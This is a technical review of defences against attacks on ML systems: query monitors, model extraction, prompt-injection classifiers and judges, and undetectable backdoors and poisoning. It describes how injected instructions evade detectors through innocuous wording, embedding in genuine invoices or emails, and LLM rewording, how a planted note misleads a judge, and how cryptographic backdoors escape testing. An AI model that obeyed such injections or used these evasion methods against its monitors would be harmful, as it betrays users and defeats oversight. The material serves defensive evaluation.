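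### Attackers who adapt, and the replies

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that these defences, including Blacklight, were not secure against attackers who adapted to them. Blacklight's designers had tested it against several countermeasures, so the result also shows how hard it is for a defence's inventors to anticipate the strongest attack.

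Loosening the definition of "similar" increases both detections and false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate from this trade-off.

Later designs are meant to use more than the similarity of two pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that relying on individual comparisons causes both problems, because harmless queries sometimes resemble each other unexpectedly and an attacker can learn to stay just outside the threshold.

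*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes another detector and concedes that an existing adaptive attack still produces adversarial examples against it. According to the paper, these examples contain so much noise that they defeat the purpose of an adversarial example. That is a fair reply if a person will look at the picture, but if the insurer's software approves small claims automatically, a noisy photograph may work just as well for the attacker. The paper also argues, without proof, that any other way around the detector would require similar amounts of noise.

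### Queries that copy a model

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and training a substitute on the answers. The substitute may be valuable in itself, or the attacker may use it to prepare adversarial examples in private.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for attempts to copy a model by examining the distances between one client's queries. For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier one that received the same label, leaving out some earlier pictures to save memory. Distances between ordinary pictures tend to follow a bell curve. Copying attacks often generate artificial pictures at fixed distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes. After collecting more than 100 distances, PRADA uses a standard statistical test to score their fit to a bell curve between 0 and 1, with lower scores meaning a poorer fit,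 and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

On handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested, with no false alarms. Two took 120 to 140 queries to detect, and the third took 5,560. On traffic signs, PRADA raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.87 but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 it caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 harmless queries. That figure excludes harmless sequences in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which caused many false alarms at the higher threshold. An insurer that receives several views of each damaged car might have the same problem.

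Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the design would need at least three to ten times as many additional queries to keep the distances looking normal. They also acknowledged that spreading the queries over enough clients defeats PRADA, because it examines each client separately. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several newer attacks, even when the attacker doesn't disguise the queries. One of these attacks copies a model by querying it with ordinary pictures from another collection.

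### Attacks that leave no sequence

An attacker with a substitute model can test thousands of alterations on their own computer and send the insurer only the finished photograph. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models trained for the same task. The attacker can even train the substitute on public data instead of copying the insurer's classifier, and so never query that classifier before the attack.

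Chen and colleagues measured the danger using a substitute with a different architecture but the same training data, which favours the attacker. Two attacks that aimed for any wrong label succeeded 74% and 59% of the time, and one that aimed for a particular label succeeded 19% of the time. Since a query detector can't detect such attacks, the researchers suggested also training the classifier on adversarial examples from several other models. This cut the three rates to 14%, 16% and 1%, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 8% to 15%, so customers would see more mistakes on honest claims.

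A first attempt can also succeed without a substitute. An attacker who has planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and needs only one photograph. An attacker who wants any mistake at all can submit different ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was 92% accurate, so finding an error would take about 13 pictures on average. Those pictures wouldn't resemble one another, so the series wouldn't look suspicious.

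### Thousands of accounts on a language model

Recent work on monitoring queries to language models has focused on copying and other misuse spread over many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

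A monitor can instead examine traffic from many accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a whole window of queries with normal traffic, even if the window mixes attackers and ordinary users. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together, using the behavior of groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks as a baseline.

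Khilar tested the method on real chatbot conversations, treating each internet address as an account and replacing 50 accounts with simulated attackers. Each attacker sent about as many queries as a typical user. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. The group method caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of the weeks held back for the final test, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, or roughly one false alarm a year with weekly testing. When the attackers mixed in ordinary prompts, one version of the method still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, while two others caught none.

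These results depend on attackers making up much of the traffic. Attackers controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that combined a useful detection rate with an acceptable false-alarm rate. When attackers increased their activity slowly, the monitor's baseline for normal traffic also shifted to include it, which sharply reduced detection.

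Harmless groups can look the same as attackers. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. An alarm therefore justifies investigating the accounts, but blocking them automatically would cut off legitimate customers.

Evading the monitor made the answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, and campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. The test used only one small model and 3,000 queries per campaign, so a wealthy attacker might make up the difference by collecting more answers.

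Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if these attackers can keep retrying from accounts the service can't link to each other, the service can't reliably stop them by monitoring requests alone without blocking many legitimate users.

Information about who owns the accounts helps much more. When Khilar's monitor was given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the total, but it was also given the campaign's size and used a threshold set on the test data. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which make new accounts more expensive. If the insurer accepts photographs only from policyholders, it has an advantage over a public chatbot, because an attacker who needs 97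 accounts also needs 97 policies.

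## Classifiers that screen prompts and documents for injected instructions

A prompt injection can succeed on the first attempt, so there may be no series of queries to detect. It may also look normal. If a repair shop adds one sentence to a genuine invoice, telling the insurer's assistant to approve the claim, the invoice is still fluent and on topic, and its perplexity and embedding barely change. The usual defence is a classifier that checks each prompt, letter or web page for injected instructions before the language model processes it.

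### Training a small model to recognise attacks

Engineers start with a small language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. They fine-tune it on known attacks and on harmless text, with a label on each example. The finished classifier converts a new text into a representation *h* and computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The result is the estimated probability of an attack, from 0 to 1, and a common threshold is 0.5. Many of these small models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so the insurer would have to split a long letter into pieces.

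These detectors are attack classifiers, though vendors often sell them as anomaly detection. Their training data doesn't show what the insurer's normal post looks like. They score a letter by how closely it resembles the attacks they were trained on, so a very strange letter can get a low score. An ordinary letter can get a high one if, for example, a claimant asks the insurer to disregard an earlier letter, because attackers use much the same words.

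Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a typical example. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta trained them on harmless web pages and prompts, known attacks, newly generated attacks, and attacks its testers had devised against earlier versions. The larger version takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre processor, and the smaller one takes about 19.

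Meta's PromptGuard 2 targets only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The original PromptGuard was also meant to catch subtler attempts to redirect a model, but Meta dropped that aim because the classifier raised too many false alarms when it had no information about what the user wanted. For example, "Approve this claim" is a legitimate instruction from an insurer's claims manager but an injection in a repair invoice, and a classifier that receives only the words can't distinguish the two.

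### Probes and judges

A probe is a much simpler classifier that uses the main language model's representation of the text. As the model processes the input, software copies the activations of one layer at the last token of the user's message and applies the formula above to them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, these activations are 4,096 numbers. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already processed the text. If the main model is available only through a web service, customers would have to run a smaller open model alongside it and attach the probe to that.

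Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also tried a version that measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new text to the average attack and to the average harmless text. This version is still an attack classifier, because it needs labelled attacks to compute the first average. On datasets not used to train either method, it classified 76% of texts correctly, compared with 82% for the probe.

The third design instructs a language-model judge, like those that screened training examples, to look for attacks. Small changes to the instructions can greatly change its results. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of the instructions on indirect injections and harmless text. The table gives the results as percentages, alongside those of a probe on the same model.

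| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain question | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge, told about indirect injection | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge, given three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Probe | 68.2 | 3.4 |

The security-analyst version flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so the insurer couldn't use it to screen its mail. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Meta's tests suggest that larger models make better judges.

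Instructions in a text can also mislead the judge screening it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 malicious texts and added a note telling the judge that they were safe. The judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, missed 71% of the texts without the note and 81% with it. PromptGuard 2's miss rate instead fell from 56% to 4%, because it can't follow instructions and the note added more of the wording that it associates with attacks.

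### Meta's case for its own detectors

On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The original PromptGuard caught only 21.2%, even though its AUC of 0.987 was slightly higher than the larger new model's 0.98. Meta built the test from datasets it hadn't used in training, but outsiders can't check it, and Meta published no results on it for competing products.

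Meta also used AgentDojo, a public test for agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as email or a web browser. AgentDojo has 97 realistic tasks and hides malicious instructions in what the tools return. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran their detectors, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, over recorded attempts at these tasks by ten language models. AlignmentCheck is a judge that compares each of the agent's actions with the user's original request. The table gives percentages.

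| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5 | 47.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9 | 43.1 |
| Both | 1.8 | 42.7 |

AlignmentCheck has context that a text classifier lacks. If the insurer's assistant starts looking up other customers' addresses while answering a question about a windscreen, that is suspicious however the attacker worded the injection. AlignmentCheck also never reads the tool outputs directly, which makes it harder to attack, though Meta warns that an injection could still reach it through the agent's reasoning.

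With both detectors running, the agents completed about 10% fewer tasks than before. AlignmentCheck needs a large model to work well, and two example checks that Meta published took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. All the attacks were of a single type, and Meta says that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied ones. The tests used recorded runs, so no attacker could react to the detectors.

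False alarms also add up when a classifier screens an agent's tool outputs, because one task can involve many of them. If a classifier flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, a task with 20 outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, therefore also measures the share of tasks in which the detector flags something. It points out that picking the threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test biases the results in the detector's favour.

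### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier by pooling several datasets, training on most of the examples and testing on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, compared this with a stricter method called leave-one-dataset-out testing. It trains the classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

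The collection's 18 datasets contained about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They covered jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract secrets, openly harmful requests and several kinds of harmless text. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds of testing.

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This means the chance that a random attack scores lower than a random harmless text rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models had AUCs of 0.998 or 0.999 with the usual method and between 0.829 and 0.920 with whole datasets left out.

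The averages combine very different results. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe recognised 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, while a probe on a small Qwen model recognised none. The insurer can therefore infer little from a high score under the usual method about how well a classifier will work on its own letters.

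Fomin also tested released detectors on the same collection, and the table gives the results as percentages. The figures for ProtectAI and Deepset come from a separate comparison that grouped the attacks slightly differently.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI | 73.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
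| Deepset | 96.6 | over 99.9 | 82.4 |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 3.7 |

ProtectAI's and Deepset's detectors are both fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, but they make opposite errors. ProtectAI's raises few false alarms but misses 92% of the indirect injections. Deepset's catches 99.8% of all the attacks in the collection but also flags more than four in five harmless texts. If 1,000 honest claimants wrote to the insurer and their letters resembled Fomin's harmless texts, ProtectAI's detector would stop about 42 letters and Deepset's about 824.

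The probe's lead over its rivals deserves some caution, because Fomin designed the comparison and works for a security company. The fall in AUC is more convincing, since it counts against Fomin's own method. The low figures for PromptGuard 2 don't contradict Meta's 97.5%, because the two tests used different attacks and thresholds, and Fomin's jailbreaks include role-play and other styles that PromptGuard 2 may not cover. But a buyer who had seen only Meta's figure would expect the classifier to perform far better than it did in Fomin's test.

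### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. One of the harmless datasets is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. If Enron emails appear in both training and testing, a classifier can label them correctly by learning what an Enron email looks like, without learning anything about attacks. Similarly, if the attacks in a dataset share an unusual layout, a classifier can label them correctly by learning that layout.

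When Fomin left the Enron emails out of the training data, the probe flagged 17.4% of them, but only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday instructions and questions. One possible reason is that most of the emails still in the training data were malicious, because another dataset, LLMail, consists entirely of injections in emails. The probe may have learned to associate the email format with attacks. That would matter to the insurer, whose mail is much more like the Enron emails than like Dolly.

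The datasets were easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, using the same representations as the probe, and it was right 89% of the time. Always choosing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

Fomin then looked for individual features that depended on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very large number of features with only a few active at once, supplied the features. If *w* is a feature's weight in a classifier trained on everything, and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after removing dataset *i*, then

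retention = the smallest value of *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w* over all datasets

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. A feature with a retention near 0 gets its weight from a single dataset, and a negative value means the feature switches from suggesting an attack to suggesting harmless text, or the reverse. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. This cut-off is arbitrary, and the count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 or 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

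This is good evidence that classifiers pick up such shortcuts, but weaker evidence that shortcuts explain the fall in AUC. Removing all 14 features lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, because other features carried much of the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Datasets with both attacks and harmless text also showed a gap. In five of them, accuracy averaged 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

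Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, changing overall accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. One, which removed the directions in the representation that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack.

Leaving datasets out of training tests whether a classifier copes with unfamiliar material, but not whether it withstands deliberate evasion. The test can also be too lenient if several datasets were built with similar methods. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) takes a related approach, training on three public collections and testing on others. One of its tests mixes attacks with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks.

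### Harmless text about security

Several released detectors flag many of the harmless prompts in the NotInject dataset. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. At those thresholds, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, and the two versions of PromptGuard 2 flagged 19% and 13%.

The researchers who made NotInject deliberately put suspicious words in its prompts, so real prompts might trigger fewer false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *PIDS-Bench* with 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They chose prompts on subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, without checking whether any detector flagged them. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 prompts from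 the combined set and disagreed about only one.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on about 27,000 examples. One was a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, and the others were fine-tuned versions of two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They measured performance on the main test set with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

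F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The word-count classifier had an F1 score of 0.966, DistilBERT 0.983 and DeBERTa 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the percentage of harmless text that each one flagged at a threshold of 0.5. For the two language models, it also shows the percentage after Shire and Kim added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data.

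| Harmless text | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa | DistilBERT, extra examples | DeBERTa, extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | not given | not given |
| Security-related, from public collections | 46.2 | 46.1 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 31.0 |
| Security-related, written by the researchers | 33.2 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

DeBERTa, the best detector by F1, wrongly flagged almost a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. These errors have little effect on F1. Adding all 872 prompts to the main test set would have multiplied its false alarms by about 13 but lowered its F1 only from 0.988 to about 0.93.

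The extra training examples almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written, which resembled those examples. They made no difference to DeBERTa's false alarms on prompts from public collections and only a small, statistically uncertain difference to DistilBERT's. Results were much the same with anywhere from 100 to 419 extra examples. A vendor could therefore train on some awkward harmless prompts, test on similar ones and report that it had solved the problem, while real users saw little improvement. Shire and Kim didn't test extra examples drawn from public collections, which might have worked better.

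Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. DeBERTa gave about 32% of all the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, so even a threshold of 0.9 would flag them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the prompts from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest share of these prompts flagged was 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for word counts and 28% for DistilBERT.

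The word-count classifier shows where some of the errors come from. Words such as "disregard", "instructions", "hidden" and "system" raise its score, but they are also common in honest discussions of security. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions to protect a legal research tool from hijacking. Prompts phrased as commands were also a problem. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assigned the model a role, set up an imaginary situation or told it to run something, compared with 25% of the others.

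These rates come from text chosen to be difficult, so they don't predict how many ordinary letters the insurer would lose. A car insurer's customers rarely discuss system prompts, though customers with cyber insurance might. Shire and Kim's tests on harmless passages from specialist fields are closer to the insurer's daily business. The word-count classifier flagged none of the medical passages but 25% of the legal ones, which came from human rights cases. DistilBERT flagged about as many legal passages on average, but the rate varied widely between training runs. Letters from claimants' lawyers could be wrongly flagged too.

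The benchmark uses static attacks and only single-turn English text, so its detection rates don't cover attackers who adapt, attacks spread over a conversation, or attacks in other languages. Shire and Kim also didn't check whether the attacks worked on a language model. These limits don't weaken the results on false alarms in English, since harmless users aren't trying to evade detection.

### Missed attacks that look safe

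An insurer could have an employee review every text with a middling score, but this would catch missed attacks only if they tend to have middling scores. Biswas tested whether they do for three released detectors and the Qwen2.5 judge, using the thresholds set in advance on ordinary prompts.

The tests included direct injections, jailbreaks and two kinds of indirect injection, in which Biswas placed an instruction at the end of an email or table. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation. Others changed the model's task without adding harmful content, for instance by making it answer in another language. The results table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed and its false-alarm rate on harmless emails and tables.

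| Detector | Direct injection | Jailbreak | Indirect, harmful content | Indirect, task hijack | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 54.8 | 13.6 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million | 53.2 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 14.5 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million | 83.7 | 8.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 judge | 31.2 | 8.1 | 46.7 | 80.5 | 0.1 |

All four detectors did well on jailbreaks, which are closest to what PromptGuard 2 was built for, but missed most of the hijacks. Thresholds that suited prompts also worked poorly on documents. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts but almost 40% of harmless documents, so the insurer would have to set a separate threshold for the documents it receives by post.

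Biswas measured how confident the detectors were about the attacks they missed by averaging 1 − *p* over those attacks. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it. This is partly because the three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any text they missed had a *p* below 0.028, which guarantees an average above 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold, with an average *p* of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. An employee who reviewed only texts with scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 would have seen none of the missed attacks.

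A better threshold would help the judge much more than the other three detectors. On hijacks, the judge had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked most attacks above harmless documents and mainly needed a different threshold. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.424, which is worse than random guessing, and the larger and smaller versions of PromptGuard 2 had AUCs of 0.625 and 0.585. Even with thresholds reset on the same harmless documents to give 1% false alarms, these three missed at least 96% of the hijacks.

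To find the cause, Biswas gave the detectors the same instructions alone and inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded hijacks an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document. A control test ruled out the extra length, leaving the innocent text around the instruction as the explanation. The larger PromptGuard 2 scored these hijacks close to zero in both settings but gave higher scores to instructions with harmful wording. Neither detector scored an instruction higher for appearing inside a document, although that is what makes it an indirect injection. The insurer's doctored invoice is one such case because "approve the claim" contains no harmful words and the rest of the invoice is genuine.

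A missed attack does no harm if the language model ignores it, so Biswas also ran the indirect injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence. About 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. Attacks that a detector missed were about as likely to work as those it caught. ProtectAI's detector and the larger PromptGuard 2 let through 53% to 68% of the working attacks, and the smaller PromptGuard 2 let through at least 97%.

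The study is small, with 210 indirect injections that all come from one dataset, BIPIA. Half of the texts were no longer than 19 tokens, far shorter than a typical letter, and the instruction always came at the end. A larger model, or one trained against injections, might have resisted more of the attacks.

Biswas then used a language model to reword 91 of the injections, keeping whichever version each detector scored lowest. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 59% of the originals and 99% of the reworded versions. But the versions reworded to evade it worked only 15% of the time on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 38% for the originals, so the classifier still made the attack less likely to succeed.

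Filters that screen for injected instructions can be much less effective against more determined attackers. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to four such filters, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

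## What has been proved about the limits of detection

A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including those not yet invented, but only where its assumptions hold, while a test shows how a detector performs against the attacks used in it. Some proofs show limits on what detectors can achieve, and others guarantee that a defence will work.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a good enough detector of manipulated inputs could, given unlimited computing time, turn it into a classifier that resists attack. The two tasks are therefore closely linked, even though noticing that someone has altered a photograph seems easier than working out what it showed before.

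Suppose the insurer's classifier and detector together make no error within a distance *r* of any natural photograph. Then the detector accepts every natural photograph, and the classifier labels it correctly. If someone alters a natural photograph by at most *r*, either the detector rejects the altered version or the classifier still labels it correctly.

Now an attacker takes *x*, a photograph of a dent, and alters it by at most *r*/2 to make *y*. If the detector accepts *y*, its label is right by assumption. If the detector rejects *y*, the insurer can still recover the label:

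1. Search all possible pictures within *r*/2 of *y* for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original *x* is within *r*/2 of *y* and the detector accepts it.
2. Call the first accepted picture *z*. It may not be *x*, but it is within *r*/2 of *y*, and *y* is within *r*/2 of *x*, so *z* is at most *r* from *x*.
3. Every accepted picture within *r* of *x* has the right label. The label of *z* is therefore "dent", and the insurer uses it for *y*.

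The proof holds even when the detector and classifier make mistakes. If they fail on some share of natural photographs, the new classifier fails on no more than that share. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The obstacle is the search for an accepted picture. If *r* is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by up to 4 in either direction. Each number then has nine possible values, so there are 9³⁰⁷² pictures to check, a count with more than 2,900 digits. No known shortcut is sure to find an accepted picture, because neural networks respond too irregularly to changes in their input.

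### Checking a detector's claims

Although nobody can run the search, buyers can use the proof to check a detector's advertised performance. If a detector handles changes of up to 8, there must also be a very slow classifier that handles changes of up to 4. If that classifier would be far better than the best known ones, either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their claim is wrong.

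A slow classifier might be better simply because it uses more computing. Tramèr can't rule this out but doubts it, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing does. Converting a detector into a classifier requires no extra data.

A detector's results imply a classifier whose accuracy under attack is at least 100% minus the detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a classifier that is right at least 56% of the time under attack. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time at half the distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. One of the 12, feature squeezing, implied 67% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best classifier reached 54%. Most of the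 designers had tested only fixed attacks, and researchers had already broken several of the detectors, some of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

The insurer could do the same calculation for a vendor. Suppose a vendor reports that its detector catches 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures altered by up to 8, with 3% false alarms and a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time. Those figures imply 87% accuracy against changes of up to 4, but the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% in 2021. The insurer should look up the current best figure and ask how the vendor chose its attacks. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained against informed attackers missed 57% of attacks at about 5% false alarms. Those results imply only 38% accuracy even with a perfect classifier, so the calculation gives no reason to doubt them.

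Detection still has some value under this theorem. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of how much alteration they withstand. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of up to 4, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes of up to 8. The option to reject pictures roughly doubled the size of the change the system could handle.

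The theorem doesn't cover stickers. Its second step adds two distances, but a sticker is usually measured by the area of one connected patch, and these areas can't be added in the same way. For example, one sticker on the bumper and another on the roof make a change that no single sticker of their combined area could make.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm to train its classifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest firm could plant a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal. The firm would keep a secret key, and anyone with the key could slightly alter any photograph to change its label.

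The first method uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The firm builds a signature check into the classifier, which treats part of each photograph as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary photographs fail the check, and the classifier labels them as usual. To use the backdoor, the firm signs a photograph and hides the signature in it, for instance by changing some colour values by 1.

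The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do, an inspector who can only submit photographs and read the answers has no feasible way to find one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. For example, if a random photograph has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, an inspector testing a billion photographs a second would need about 10²² years to expect to find one. Seeing triggered photographs doesn't help anyone else make new ones, and an attacker can sign another if one is blocklisted.

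The first method doesn't hide the signature check from an inspector who can read the classifier's weights. The second method is designed to fool even this inspector, but the proof covers only very simple networks, in which the single hidden layer has random weights and training adjusts only the output layer.

The firm runs the agreed training program on the insurer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The hidden weights appear to follow a bell curve, but along one secret direction they cluster around evenly spaced values. Adding the secret key to a photograph reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the decision. Methods that look for unusual variance, such as spectral signatures, fail because the clustering hardly changes the variance. Distinguishing these weights from untampered ones would require solving problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices,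 that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on a different assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second method a proof of concept. They left open whether the backdoor would survive training all of a network's layers, which is what developers normally do. The key is also the same for every photograph, so anyone who gets one photograph both with and without the alteration can subtract one from the other to find the key and use it. The signature method doesn't have this weakness.

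### Why poisoning is different

Both methods require control of the training process. The attacker rewrites the classifier in the first and chooses the random numbers used in training in the second. A repair shop that sends the insurer bad photographs can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, partly because of spectral signatures. Newer attacks get past spectral signatures, which weakens that argument, but those attacks don't come with a proof that every detector must fail.

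Kaneko (2026) proved part of this distinction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker's trigger rule can affect training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works, the training program has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could therefore run the same program and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too complicated for any feasible program to learn, the backdoor won't work.

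Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number in a single secret position. The attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary sequences 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's did so 85% to 93% of the time. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new sequences.

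This result is reassuring about recovering a trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender needs access to the model and representative, labelled examples of the trigger. The main experiments gave both sides 10,000 of these examples, but a company screening new data usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as often happens in clean-label attacks.

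### Limiting the damage from poison that gets through

Other proofs favour the defender. To see how much they would help, suppose the insurer buys 10,000 photographs to train a neural network. A dishonest repair shop supplied 100 of them, each with a small trigger and a wrong label. The insurer also has 500 trusted photographs taken by its own assessors.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm poison can do after a filter has removed outliers. Their argument accepts that some poison will get through. It uses the loss, a penalty for each wrong or uncertain answer, and sets an approximate upper limit on the average loss:

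limit = average loss on clean data + *e* × largest loss on any example the filter would accept

Here *e* is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The formula gives a valid limit for any candidate model, and an algorithm looks for the model with the lowest limit. In the classifiers studied, every error has a loss of at least 1, so the limit also applies to the error rate. If the clean loss is 0.08, *e* is 3% and the filter accepts examples with a loss of up to 2, the limit is 0.14, or an error rate of 14%. If the filter accepts examples with a loss of up to 10, the limit rises to 38%.

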